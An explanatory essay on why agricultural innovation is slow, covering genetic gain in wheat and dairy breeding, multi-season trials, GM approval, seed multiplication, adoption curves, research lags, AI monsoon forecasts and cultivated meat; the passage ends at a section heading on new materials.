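The wheat programme makes new crosses every year, so it can produce a variety every year even though each one takes twelve. How much better each variety is than the last depends on genetic gain, the improvement in a trait per year of breeding. Breeders calculate it with the breeder's equation:

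gain per year = i × r × σ / L

The selection intensity i measures how strictly the breeder selects. It is 1.75 if the best 10 of 100 candidates become parents. The accuracy r is the correlation between the candidates' estimated and true genetic merit, so perfect estimates have an accuracy of 1. The genetic variation σ is the standard deviation of true genetic merit among the candidates. The generation interval L is the average age at which parents produce the offspring used for further breeding.

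Prediction helps most when it lets breeders shorten the cycle. Suppose that selection intensity (i) is 1.75, accuracy is 0.7 and a generation takes five years. The gain is 1.75 × 0.7 / 5, or 0.245σ a year. An AI system that judged every candidate perfectly would raise it to 0.35σ. A predictor with an accuracy of only 0.5 would raise it to 0.58σ, more than twice the original rate, if it worked on seedlings and so let the breeder choose parents after a year and a half. Its accuracy could drop to 0.21 before the faster programme did worse than the original one.

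Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, reach the same conclusion by comparing the gain from the alternatives with the work they require. Choosing the best 10 of 1,000 candidates instead of 10 of 100 raises selection intensity (i) from 1.75 to 2.67, which adds 52% to the gain but takes roughly ten times the work. Better field trials help even less. Accuracy is the square root of heritability, the share of the variation in trial results that parents can pass on. Raising heritability from 0.6 to 0.8 takes many more trial sites and adds only 15% to the gain.

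Cobb and colleagues also simulated a conventional programme that tests 1,000 lines in one four-year cycle, and a fast one that tests 100 lines a year and picks new parents every year. Even with half the heritability, the fast programme gained 686 kilograms per hectare in four years, against 455 for the conventional one. The simulation relies on the same theory as the equation, so this result was almost certain. Field evidence is more persuasive. They cite an oat programme from the 1970s that completed a cycle every year and raised yields by 5.4% a year. They put the gain of public programmes serving small farmers in poorer countries at well under 1% a year, and think at least 2% is achievable.

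The oat programme shortened its breeding cycle by separating the selection of parents from the development of varieties. A parent needs good genes but, unlike a variety, does not have to breed true, so breeders can cross promising plants years before their descendants are uniform enough to sell. Lines meant for farmers still need years of testing, but breeders no longer wait for the results before making the next cross. Breeders have known how to do this for about fifty years, so much of the present generation interval is due to habit and organisation.

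The equation leaves out conflicts between traits, which *In pursuit of a better world* describes as frequent. *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield and quality* (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2016) reports a genetic correlation of −0.84 between yield and protein concentration in German winter wheat. Between 1983 and 2014, yields in official trials rose by 24% while protein concentration fell by 8%. If breeders selected for yield alone, faster selection would also make the wheat's bread-making quality decline faster.

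### How breeders have shortened the cycle

Norman Borlaug, an American plant scientist who began working in Mexico in 1944, used shuttle breeding to grow two generations of wheat a year instead of one. He grew the first in winter in the irrigated lowlands of Sonora, then took the seed more than 1,000 kilometres to the highlands near Toluca and grew the second in summer. Day length differs between the two places, so by choosing plants that did well in both, he unintentionally selected ones that hardly responded to it. Their descendants later thrived in countries as far apart as India and Turkey.

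Genomic selection saves time by letting breeders evaluate plants and animals before their traits can be measured. Breeders first read the DNA and measure the performance of a training population. They then use a statistical model to estimate how much each of thousands of DNA markers raises or lowers a trait. After that, they can read the DNA of a seedling or newborn calf, add up the estimated effects of its markers, and use the total to decide whether to breed from it.

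The best measurements of its effect come from dairy cattle. Bulls give no milk, so breeders used to judge a bull by his daughters, which first had to be born, grow up and calve. According to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, the first official American evaluations based on DNA appeared in January 2009, and within a few years farmers were using mostly bulls that had no other kind of evaluation. *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* gives the generation intervals for American Holsteins before the change and after five years of it:

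| Parents | Before genomic selection | Five years after its start |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | about 7 years | about 3 years |
| Fathers of cows | about 7 years | about 5 years |
| Mothers of bulls | about 4 years | about 3 years |
| Mothers of cows | about 4 years | about 3.6 years |

The average of the four fell from 5.5 years to about 3.7. Fathers' intervals seem to have kept falling, since *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* cites a drop from 7 years to under 2.5 after nine years.

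*The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared French bulls of three breeds before and after genomic selection was introduced. Generation intervals shortened by a factor of 1.7 in Montbéliarde cattle, 1.9 in Normande and 2 in Holstein, while annual genetic gain rose by 50%, 71% and 33%. If each generation had improved as much as before, annual gain would have risen by 70%, 90% and 100%. Progress per generation therefore fell by about a tenth in Montbéliarde and Normande cattle and by a third in Holsteins. A likely reason is that DNA predicts a young bull's merit less accurately than the milk of many daughters does.

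Faster breeding can also use up genetic variation faster. In North American Holsteins, the average inbreeding coefficient rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016, according to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*. The coefficient here is the share of the genome in which an animal's two copies are identical over long stretches. If it keeps rising, σ shrinks and later generations improve more slowly. Software that balances each mating's merit against the parents' relatedness can slow the rise in inbreeding.

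Crop breeders have so far gained less time than dairy breeders. Dairy farmers can use a promising young bull at once, but a wheat breeder with a promising seedling still has to turn it into a uniform line and test it. In Nannuru and colleagues' simulated programmes, using genomic selection and growing extra winter generations in a greenhouse shortens the twelve years by one or two. The wheat programme in *The effect of selection on allele frequencies and diversity in wheat* combines genomic selection with field selection in its first two trial stages. Only 1.9% of the lines that entered the first stage reached the fourth.

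Much shorter cycles exist mainly in simulations. *Genomic selection strategies for clonally propagated crops* models programmes that choose parents from seedling DNA alone, up to three times a year. The prediction model tends to lose accuracy as the plants become less like the training population, so breeders have to grow and measure new plants to update it. Cobb and colleagues doubted in 2019 that purely genomic schemes would be feasible in many crops for some years, because the training populations are so large and expensive.

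Speed breeding makes plants develop faster. Growers keep them under lamps for up to 22 hours a day at a controlled temperature and harvest the seed early. *Role of Genetics, Genomics, and Breeding Approaches to Combat Stripe Rust* reports up to six generations a year in spring wheat, barley, peas and chickpeas, and four in canola. An ordinary greenhouse gives two or three, according to *Smart breeding approaches in post-genomics era for developing climate-resilient food crops*. Winter wheat gains less because it needs several weeks of cold before it flowers.

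Speed breeding shortens only part of a breeding programme, so growing six generations a year does not make the whole programme six times faster. *Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* assumes that speed breeding compresses the first four years of an eight-year bean programme into one. The other four years are unchanged, so the programme takes five years and runs only 1.6 times faster. This is another case of Amdahl's law, with half of the work done four times faster. Speed breeding would increase genetic gain more if breeders also used it to cross new parents sooner.

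The equivalent for apples is to make young trees flower early. Researchers have added a gene that lets seedlings skip most of their juvenile phase, which normally lasts 5 to 10 years and sometimes 12, according to *Recent Developments and Strategies for the Application of Agrobacterium-Mediated Transformation of Apple*. This helps most when a useful gene comes from a wild apple with tiny, sour fruit. The first cross gives seedlings that are half wild, and each further cross with a good apple halves the wild share, to about 3% after four more. *Generation of advanced fire blight-resistant apple (Malus × domestica) selections* estimates that this could take more than 20 years with ordinary trees, and reports reaching the fifth generation in seven years with early-flowering ones. In the last generation, breeders can pick seedlings that did not inherit the flowering gene, but these grow at the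 normal pace, so breeders still have to wait to taste the fruit.

Gene editing can avoid the repeated crosses altogether. The best-known method, CRISPR, uses a short piece of RNA to guide an enzyme to a chosen place in the genome, where it cuts the DNA. The cell then repairs the cut, which changes the gene. A breeder who knows which gene to alter can edit it in an existing variety and leave the rest of the genome almost untouched. In 2021 a Japanese company began selling a tomato that it had edited to contain more of the amino acid GABA.

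Gene editing could also help a breeder tell which of two neighbouring genes raises yield. She can switch off each gene in turn and compare the plants, instead of searching many seedlings for the rare one that inherited only one of them. The method helps much less with traits that depend on thousands of genes with tiny effects, such as yield, because nobody has identified most of those genes.

### What AI tools have added

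Genomic selection has the clearest measured effect on breeding of any form of prediction, and recent AI has contributed little to it. The dairy evaluations relied mostly on linear statistics and decades of milk records. More flexible machine-learning models might raise accuracy, especially where genes affect one another, but they also need measurements from plants or animals.

Many of the newer tools are for phenotyping, the measurement of living plants. Jawoo Koo's *Why crop breeding is entering an era of collaboration with AI* describes the plans of CGIAR, a publicly funded network of agricultural research centres. Breeders there still walk through fields and score plants by eye. Through a partnership with Google, CGIAR began testing robots made by Mineral in about 2022. Koo says its programmes will soon be able to use AI to measure plants in pictures from phones, drones and robots. Other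 projects aim to predict a plant's traits from its DNA, analyse conversations with farmers or handle seed requests through a chatbot. He acknowledges that some earlier technologies were too expensive or hard to adapt to local conditions. He reports no shorter breeding cycle or higher genetic gain from any of the tools, so for now they count as plans and trials.

Older research supports part of the promise. Cobb and colleagues cite two wheat studies in which measurements from aircraft or drones, combined with pedigrees or DNA, predicted yield almost as accurately as harvesting the plots. A breeder could plant more candidates and harvest only some of them, which raises selection intensity (i) at little cost. Automatic recording should also prevent typing errors. In a simulation that Cobb and colleagues describe, errors in as little as 1% of the data noticeably reduced genetic gain, because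 a wrong entry often makes a mediocre plant look outstanding.

Koo argues that faster measurement leads to faster decisions and so to earlier varieties, but this depends on when the next crop must be sown. A breeder who has all winter to analyse the harvest gains no time by finishing in a day. Winter wheat in northern Europe, however, ripens in July or August and is sown again in October, so a breeder who finishes the analysis in November must wait another year. In that case, finishing a few weeks sooner could save twelve months, which is more than Amdahl's law would predict from the time the analysis takes.

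### Why trials need several seasons

Wheat yield depends far more on where and when the crop grows than on its variety. Laidig and colleagues attribute 76% of the variation in German trial yields to the environment and 9% to the variety. Most of the environmental variation has little effect on comparisons between varieties, since all the varieties in a trial share the same good or bad year. Comparisons become less reliable when the weather suits some varieties better than others. A dry June may favour an early variety that has nearly filled its grain, and a wet one may favour a later variety. Statisticians call this genotype-by-year interaction, where "genotype" means a variety or candidate line.

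If a breeder tests a variety at the same s sites for y years, the variance of its average result, measured against the rest of the trial, is approximately

V = GY/y + GL/s + (GLY + E)/(y × s)

GY is the variance from genotype-by-year interaction. GL comes from a variety doing better at some sites year after year, GLY from its response to one site in one year, and E from sources of error such as uneven soil within a trial. Adding sites shrinks every term except GY/y, because a season that suits a variety tends to suit it across the whole region.

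Hartung, Laidig and Piepho (2023), in *Effects of systematic data reduction on trend estimation from German registration trials*, estimated these quantities from 34 years of winter wheat trials with 77,802 observations. With yields in decitonnes (units of 100 kilograms) per hectare, GY was 3.16, GL 2.25, GLY 9.62 and E 9.36. The formula then gives these results:

| Trial | GY/y | Other terms | Total variance | Typical error per hectare |
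|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 season, 10 sites | 3.16 | 2.12 | 5.28 | 230 kg |
| 1 season, 30 sites | 3.16 | 0.71 | 3.87 | 197 kg |
| 1 season, unlimited sites | 3.16 | 0 | 3.16 | 178 kg |
| 3 seasons, 10 sites | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.91 | 138 kg |

A trial at ten sites for three years gives half the variance of a trial at thirty sites for one year, and less variance than a one-year trial at any number of sites.

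The remaining errors are large compared with the differences breeders are trying to detect. Hartung and colleagues estimate that breeding raises German wheat yields by about 56 kilograms per hectare a year. When a breeder compares two varieties, both results contain errors, so the typical error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single result. With one season of trials at unlimited sites, the error of the difference is around 250 kilograms per hectare, or four and a half years of breeding progress.

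German officials test all candidate varieties at about 11 sites in the first year and drop around half after that season. They test the remaining candidates at about 13 sites in the second year, and those that reach the third year at about 24. Dropping weak candidates early saves a great deal of land and work, but the successful ones still need all three years of testing.

Other crops, such as monsoon rice, have less need for extra seasons. In figures from *50 years of rice breeding in Bangladesh*, the genotype-by-year variance of monsoon rice is 6% of the variance between varieties, compared with 24% for the German wheat. The rice varieties differ much more in how they respond to particular sites in particular years, and testing at more sites averages out these differences. One season at a very large number of sites would give an accuracy of about 0.97 for the rice and 0.90 for the wheat.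 More land and labour could therefore replace much of the second and third years of trials for monsoon rice.

These variances describe ordinary seasons, but farmers also care about rare ones. If a killing frost comes one year in ten, a three-year trial has only a 27% chance of including it. Disease resistance is even harder to test because the fungi evolve. *Long-term breeding progress of yield, yield-related, and disease resistance traits* followed German varieties that stayed in trials for many years and compared plots with and without fungicide. Over ten years, the yield lost without fungicide grew by about 280 kilograms per hectare for winter wheat and about 570 for triticale, a cross between wheat and rye. A variety's resistance at release is a poor guide to how long that resistance will last, since the strains that will overcome it may not exist yet.

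### What can stand in for a season

A crop model is a program that calculates a crop's growth day by day from temperature, sunlight, water and soil. Researchers can use one to simulate a new variety under forty years of past weather in minutes. This works best for traits with well-understood causes, such as flowering date, which depends largely on temperature and day length. It works less well for yield, which also depends on factors that many models treat crudely or leave out, including insects, fungi and stems that collapse in a storm.

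The model also needs data on how the new variety differs from others. Some of this can come from its DNA, from related varieties or from measurements in a growth chamber. If these data let a model explain half of the genotype-by-year variance in German wheat, GY would fall from 3.16 to 1.58, and one season at many sites would be as informative as two. If the model explained two thirds, one season would be as informative as three. That would shorten trials considerably, and it is a plausible target for AI because Germany has decades of trial records to train on. However, those records cover only 0.65% of the possible combinations of genotype, site and year, and they contain nothing on a variety bred this year.

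Even without a crop model, past weather records show how often each kind of season occurs, so a breeder who happened to get two wet years out of three can give the dry year more weight. Weighting cannot show how a variety performs in a kind of season that the trials missed. It can also make the average less reliable, because the average then depends more on a single year.

In controlled environments, researchers can infect wheat with rust in January or heat it for three days while it flowers, and repeat the test the following month. *Role of Genetics, Genomics, and Breeding Approaches to Combat Stripe Rust* reports that breeders have already used speed-breeding facilities to select wheat for resistance to leaf rust and for root angle. These facilities are less suited to selecting for yield. A potted plant has little room for roots and no crowded stand of neighbours, so the plant that yields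 most in the chamber may not yield most in the field.

In managed field trials, researchers grow the crop in a region where almost no rain falls during the growing season, so they can create a drought of any severity by turning off the irrigation. This keeps a wet summer from ruining a drought trial, but the crop still takes a season to grow, and the soil and pests are specific to that region. All these substitutes are probably most useful for discarding candidates early, so that the few that reach the long trials are better. For the final choice, a farmer who will sow the variety on thousands of hectares has good reason to want results from some real seasons as well.

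### Soil experiments that last for generations

Changes in soil can take far longer to measure than differences between varieties. John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert began the Broadbalk experiment at Rothamsted, England, in 1843 to compare manure and mineral fertilisers on winter wheat, and it is still running. One harvest was enough to show that fertilised wheat yields more, but the effect on the soil's organic matter took decades to develop.

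If a new practice adds 0.3 tonnes of carbon per hectare to the soil each year, and microbes break down 2% of the accumulated extra carbon a year, the extra carbon builds up until losses match additions, at 15 tonnes per hectare. The soil gets halfway there after about 35 years and reaches 90% after about 115. Testing more plots would give a more precise average but would not shorten that time.

Rothamsted's scientists have used their long records to build a computer model of soil carbon that others can apply to fields without such records. The station also keeps old soil and crop samples, so researchers can measure things that nobody thought to measure when the samples were taken. AI could help with both the modelling and the new measurements, and it could help detect change sooner. If sampling can detect only a change of 3 tonnes, the new practice takes about 11 years to show an effect.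 Cheaper sensors and better statistics that could detect a change of 1 tonne would cut this to about three and a half years.

Even if a gain were detected early, its eventual size would remain unknown. Suppose microbes in a second soil break down 6% of the added carbon each year, so that the gain levels off at 5 tonnes. After three and a half years, this soil would have gained 0.95 tonnes and the first soil 1.01. With measurements accurate to about a tonne, an analyst could not tell which soil will eventually gain three times as much carbon as the other.

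## Agriculture: from a new variety to food on the market

A wheat line that passes its final trials may exist only as a few hundred kilograms of seed. Before anyone eats bread made from it, regulators have to approve it, seed growers have to multiply it and farmers have to decide to sow it. For some crops, these steps take longer than the breeding.

### Approval

How long approval takes depends largely on how the breeder made the plant. For a conventionally bred wheat in Germany, the main requirement is three years of official trials. A genetically modified (GM) crop, which usually carries a gene from another species, also needs a safety assessment in the countries that will grow it and in many that will import it.

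Two surveys asked large developers how long it takes to bring one GM trait, such as resistance to an insect, from the start of a discovery project to the market. ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) and AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) report the results:

| | 2011 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Companies surveyed | 6 | 4 |
| Total time | 13.1 years | 16.5 years |
| Regulatory phase | 5.5 years | about 8.4 years |
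| Total cost | $136 million | $116 million |

Regulation accounts for at least most of the extra 3.4 years. AgroPages reports that regulatory time rose by almost 140%, which implies an earlier figure of 3.5 years instead of 5.5, so the surveys may differ in what they count as regulatory time. If the lower figure is right, regulatory time grew by more than 3.4 years while the rest of the work became faster.

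Ontario Grain Farmer's *Putting a price on plant biotechnology* (2012) reports that CropLife International, a trade association of pesticide and biotechnology companies, led the 2011 survey. CropLife also distributes the 2022 survey. The companies supplied the timings themselves and would benefit from lighter rules. Both surveys cover only traits approved for cultivation in two countries and for import in at least five, so a crop meant only for its home market should take less time.

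A long wait also affects which crops companies develop. At a discount rate of 10% a year, income that arrives 8.4 years late is worth less than half as much, so annual sales have to be about 2.2 times as high to justify the same investment. Few crops have seed sales that large. In 2019, maize, soya, cotton and canola made up more than 98% of the world's 190 million hectares of GM crops.

Pesticides are a rough test of what faster discovery achieves on its own. *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M* (Bueno, 2026) describes another survey for CropLife, in which a new product took an average of 11.4 years. Seed Today reports that companies had become more efficient at discovery, but the survey still points to extended development times, which Bueno attributes to a growing regulatory burden.

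Part of the regulatory phase is physical work, since companies have to grow a GM crop in the field to collect safety data and often feed it to rats for 90 days. Other delays arise because the law requires steps to happen in a set order. For example, China long accepted applications to import a GM crop only after the exporting country had approved the crop. AI could draft the applications for both countries in a day, but the company would still have to wait for the exporting country's decision before applying to China.

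Changing the rules can therefore save far more time than speeding up the paperwork, but rules change slowly. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the EU's GM legislation. The European Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and the Parliament and Council adopted them on 17 June 2026. The new regulation entered into force a month later but applies only from 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling. Until then, gene-edited plants need the same approval as other GM crops.

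The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes the two categories that the regulation creates for plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs). NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, they treat the plant like any other variety, though its seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, the two traits that made GM maize a commercial success, cannot count as NGT-1.

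A January 2026 report for the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment lists Canada, the United States, Argentina and Japan as countries that more or less deregulated gene-edited plants some time ago. England opened a simplified route in November 2025. A gene-edited wheat that qualifies for one of these routes avoids most of the extra years that a GM wheat would need, but it still has to go through the same variety trials as any other wheat.

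### Multiplying the seed

Seed growers might sow 150 kilograms of wheat per hectare and harvest 6 tonnes, 40 times what they sowed. If they start with 100 kilograms of a new variety, they have 4 tonnes after one season, 160 after two and 6,400 after three, enough to sow about 43,000 hectares. Potatoes multiply only about tenfold in a season, so the same increase would take five seasons.

Extra land does not help at first, because the growers have too little seed to fill it. They can sow more thinly, since a wheat plant with more room grows more stems. If this raises the multiplication factor to 100, they have 1,000 tonnes after two seasons. They can also grow an extra crop in the other hemisphere during the winter, or start multiplying several candidates before the final trial results and discard the ones that are not selected. AI could make this early start less expensive by predicting more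 accurately which candidate will be selected. That would save a season or two, although the plants would not grow any faster.

Anyone counting new varieties has to allow for this delay. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of American farm research, Alston and Pardey (2022) treat a wheat variety as new for its first three years in commercial use, partly because producing enough seed takes time.

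Fruit trees take even longer. According to *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008), a tree or vine needs three to five years after planting to reach commercial yields and another five to ten to reach its maximum. Almond and orange growers typically replace an orchard only after about 20 years, so they often don't plant a better variety until the old trees wear out.

### How new crops spread

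Once seed is plentiful, a careful farmer will usually try it on one field first. The trial takes a season, and the farmer may want to repeat it if the weather is unusual. Neighbours wait for the results. Millers and food companies may also need time, especially if the crop produces a different kind of flour or oil.

The economist Zvi Griliches published the classic study of this process in 1957. He followed the spread of hybrid maize, which seed companies produce by crossing inbred lines and which yields much more than older types. In each region, the share of maize land under hybrids followed an S-shaped logistic curve:

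P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share in year t, K is the ceiling at which adoption levels off, a sets the starting date and b is the speed. Adoption is slow at first because few farmers have experience to pass on, and slows again near the ceiling because few are left to persuade.

In Iowa, hybrids rose from 10% of maize land in 1936 to 90% in 1940. With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic growth rate b is about 1.1, so the share roughly tripled each year at the beginning. The country as a whole took 19 years to reach 80%. Farmers in Alabama started much later than those in Iowa, largely because breeders first had to develop hybrids for the southern climate. Better persuasion would therefore not have removed much of the national delay, because it came from the time needed for breeding. Griliches also found that hybrids spread faster where they were more profitable, though he conceded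 in 1980 that the ceiling could change with economic conditions.

Alston and colleagues compare hybrid maize with later crops and with machines:

| Innovation on American farms | Spread | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid maize, Iowa | 10% to 90% of maize land | 4 years |
| Hybrid maize, whole country | to 80% of maize land | 19 years |
| GM maize, whole country | to 80% of maize land | 13 years |
| Electricity | 7% to over 90% of farms | 30 years |
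| Tractors | under 5% to almost 90% of farms | about 50 years |

GM maize spread faster than hybrids mainly because all the states started adopting it at the same time. Alston and colleagues think better communications and better-educated farmers may also have helped. However, they estimate that regulatory approval may have added five to ten years before the spread could begin, so the whole process was not clearly shorter. Tractors took so long to spread partly because they kept changing, and the machines of 1970 could do things that those of 1920 could not. Many small farms could also use a tractor profitably only after they had merged into larger ones.

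Farmers also need time to replace one good variety with a slightly better one. The average age of the wheat varieties in American fields, weighted by area, fell from 36.4 years in 1919 to 16.0 in 1960 and 9.3 in 2019, according to Alston and Pardey. If breeders improve wheat by 1% a year, the average field is about 9% behind the newest varieties. If AI doubled the rate of improvement and farmers kept replacing varieties at the same pace, yields in the fields would also grow twice as fast, but with a delay of about nine years. AI advisers could shorten the delay by telling farmers which variety suits their soil, but that would be a one-off gain, unlike the yearly gains from faster breeding.

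### The research lag

The research lag is the time between spending on research and its effect on farm output, so it includes breeding, approval and adoption. The best-known estimate for American farming comes from a study by Julian Alston, Philip Pardey and two other economists, which Alston and colleagues summarise. The study uses data on farm productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) in 48 states from 1949 to 2002 and on public research spending since 1890.

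The economists assume that productivity depends on a stock of useful knowledge, K, which past research spending, R, has built up:

K in year t = w₀R(t) + w₁R(t−1) + w₂R(t−2) + … + w₅₀R(t−50)

The weight wₙ measures how much the spending of n years ago contributes today. The economists assumed that the weights follow a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that rises from near zero to a single peak and then declines, instead of estimating 51 weights separately. They chose the curve that best explained productivity. They also allowed for the possibility that research in one state benefits farmers in others. In their preferred model, the effect of research spending peaks after 24 years, is mostly over after 35 and lasts up to 50.

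One curve with this peak has weights proportional to (n + 1)⁹ × 0.7ⁿ. On that curve, research delivers about 1% of its total effect in the first ten years and about a quarter in the first 20. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) tested several alternatives in *R&D lags in economic models* and again preferred a 50-year gamma curve. In a staff-paper version, Wang and colleagues estimate that a 1% larger knowledge stock raises productivity by 0.28%.

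These figures allow a rough estimate of how a sudden increase in research would affect productivity if the old lags still applied. Suppose spending has been constant for decades and then doubles permanently. Productivity would be about 0.3% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, 6% higher after 20 years, and 21% higher in the end. Research is still a good investment despite the wait, since the study estimates that each extra dollar spent on state research and advice to farmers brings an average national benefit of $32.

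The wheat variety Pioneer 2375 illustrates why the lag is so long. It was released in 1989 and had become the second most popular wheat in the United States by the mid-1990s. Breeders had developed or discovered 31 of the 133 documented varieties in its family tree before 1920. Work on a variety can therefore keep raising yields through its descendants long after farmers have stopped growing it.

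The timing of the peak is much less certain than the finding that the lag lasts decades. Research spending has mostly risen smoothly, so spending 15 years ago and 24 years ago tend to move together, and it is hard to tell from the data which of them raised productivity. In 1979, Griliches advised economists to choose the shape of the curve from what they already knew about research rather than expect to determine it from the data.

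The choice of model strongly affects the estimated timing. When Alston, Pardey and their co-authors used the plain values of their variables instead of logarithms, the peak moved from year 24 to year 13, although statistical tests favoured the logarithms. In a rival model by Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson, the effect lasts 35 years and peaks between years 10 and 15. Alston and colleagues acknowledge that they can barely distinguish the two models using the data. In a later round of estimates that Alston and Pardey describe, the best gamma curve was almost identical to Huffman and Evenson's. University of Wisconsin researchers also found that private research has its strongest effect after 5 to 10 years and public research after 15 to 25, according to the university's agricultural college, UW–Madison CALS. This is probably because companies do more of the work closest to a finished product.

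All these estimates describe research done without modern AI, and they average many kinds of work, from basic genetics to advice for farmers. They do not show that any particular discovery must take 24 years to reach its peak effect. If AI shortened breeding by five years, the peak for that kind of research should come about five years earlier. Bringing it much earlier than that would also require faster approval and adoption.

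### Research effort and crop yields

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. They estimated that the effective number of researchers in the American economy rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth slowed. They found the same pattern in maize, soya, cotton and wheat, where research effort grew several times over but yields did not rise any faster.

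Alston and Pardey accept that growth per researcher has fallen but dispute that this means researchers have become less effective. Bloom and his colleagues compare growth with research done at about the same time, and their model assumes that a discovery raises productivity immediately and permanently. But a wheat variety takes years to develop, and the fungi it resists eventually evolve to overcome its resistance, so some research is needed just to keep yields from falling. If knowledge loses its value in this way, constant research spending eventually produces constant productivity, even when researchers are as effective as before.

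They also measure productivity in wheat breeding directly. Since about 1970, American wheat breeding has employed the equivalent of around 200 full-time scientists, with no strong upward trend. The number of new varieties reaching farmers rose from between 20 and 30 a year around 1990 to about 70 in the mid-2010s, so by this count wheat breeders have become more productive.

The count can overstate progress, because a company can release several similar varieties where it used to release one. Alston and Pardey reply that the number of genetically distinct varieties has also grown. But despite the extra varieties, wheat yields have risen by roughly the same number of kilograms each year, which is a shrinking percentage. Breeders may well be producing more varieties per scientist, with each variety bringing a smaller improvement.

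If Bloom and his colleagues are right, AI will have to supply ever more research just to keep yields growing at the same percentage rate, which it could plausibly do. If Alston and Pardey are right, a large share of today's breeding is maintenance, and AI that took over much of it would free breeders to work on raising yields. In either case, a new idea would still take years to reach the harvest.

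### Monsoon forecasts by text message

Some agricultural innovations avoid almost all of these delays. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Many of these farmers depend on rain. If they sow after a few early showers and a dry spell follows, the seedlings may die and the farmers have to buy seed again.

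The forecasts combined two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. They estimated how likely the rainy season was to begin in a given week, up to four weeks ahead. Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day that far in advance, but the start of the rainy season depends on larger and slower movements of the atmosphere. That year the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for about three weeks, and the forecasts predicted the pause.

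In telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their plans, mostly by preparing land or sowing at a different time. The surveys relied on farmers' own accounts and did not measure harvests, so they do not show how much farmers gained. Fiona Burlig and colleagues found better evidence that such forecasts change behaviour in an earlier randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana, using a forecast made without AI. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on their crops.

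The speed was possible because the product was information. Developers could train the models on decades of existing weather data and check them against past monsoons without waiting for a new one. The farmers already had phones, seed and fields, so nobody had to breed, multiply or license anything. A forecast can help them avoid losses and make better use of the varieties they have, but it does not raise the yield those varieties can reach in a good year.

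### Meat without the animal

Cultivated meat is an attempt to produce meat without waiting for an animal to grow. A beef calf spends about nine months in the womb and usually more than a year growing before slaughter. Producers of cultivated meat instead grow animal cells in a bioreactor, a steel tank that supplies nutrients and oxygen and keeps the temperature steady. The number of cells can double in about a day, so a batch takes weeks. Developers can also test a new recipe for the nutrient liquid without raising an animal.

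Growing meat from cultured cells removes the slowest biological step but adds an industrial one, building bioreactors. At present cell-culture productivity, supplying about 0.3% of the meat the world is likely to produce in 2030 would take roughly 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the entire pharmaceutical industry. If AI helped producers get ten times as much meat from each litre of capacity, they would still need roughly 1.1 to 4.4 times the industry's capacity. How fast companies could build these bioreactors depends partly on how much of the construction robots take over.

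Even with better technology, cultivated meat still needs legal approval and willing buyers. Seven American states, Italy and Hungary have banned it, largely under pressure from farmers. At a 2026 conference on sustainable protein, most members of a panel asked to choose between fast approval, a 100,000-litre reactor and a large fall in the cost of nutrients chose fast approval. AI can prepare a better safety file, but an official may still have to sign the decision and take the blame if something goes wrong. Some consumers distrust meat grown in a tank, and AI could produce persuasive advertising for cattle farmers as well as for cultivated meat companies.

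An analysis from March 2026 asks whether AGI would overcome all these obstacles, and gives an example with five probabilities:

| Condition | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| AGI solves the remaining science | 95% |
| Producers can scale up affordably | 85% |
| Regulators become much faster | 50% |
| Political opposition eases | 40% |
| Consumers accept the product | 70% |

If the conditions are independent, the probability that all five hold is the product of the five numbers, or about 11%. The author stresses that these numbers are examples, not a forecast. They mainly illustrate that a series of steps can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is fairly likely to.

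But the conditions are probably not independent. If the science goes well, manufacturing becomes easier, and if the meat sells well in one country, other countries lose more by banning it. Success could also make farmers oppose it more strongly. With the same five probabilities, the chance that all five conditions are met could be anywhere from zero to 40%, the probability of the least likely condition, depending on how they are related.

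Treating each condition as a single yes or no may also make the outlook seem worse than it is. A country that bans cultivated meat can lift the ban ten years later, and producers can meanwhile sell it elsewhere. If they need only the markets where it is already legal, the fourth condition no longer applies and the combined probability rises to 28%.

A deeper objection is that institutions would change after AGI. Critics argue that if AI could do nearly all work at low cost, most people might be unemployed, AI might replace the regulators, and today's farm lobbies might no longer matter. On this view, assuming that politics would stay the same is as bold a prediction as any other. The author accepts that most of the analysis would fail if a superintelligence arrived soon after AGI, but thinks that laws requiring human decisions, and people's attachment to familiar food, could last for some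 time.

The objection is stronger against some obstacles than others. A government could repeal a ban in a week or let AI review safety files overnight, so those delays might disappear if society changed enough. But the 11-to-44-fold gap would remain until someone built the tanks or found a way to grow far more meat in each one.

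## New materials: from predicted structure to usable product

Chemists can mix and bake a ceramic powder in about a day, whereas plant breeders have to wait for growing seasons. But before anyone can use a new material, researchers still have to predict a stable structure, find a way to make it, confirm what they have made, measure its properties and produce it in quantity. AI has had its largest effect so far on prediction.

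### What a stability calculation shows

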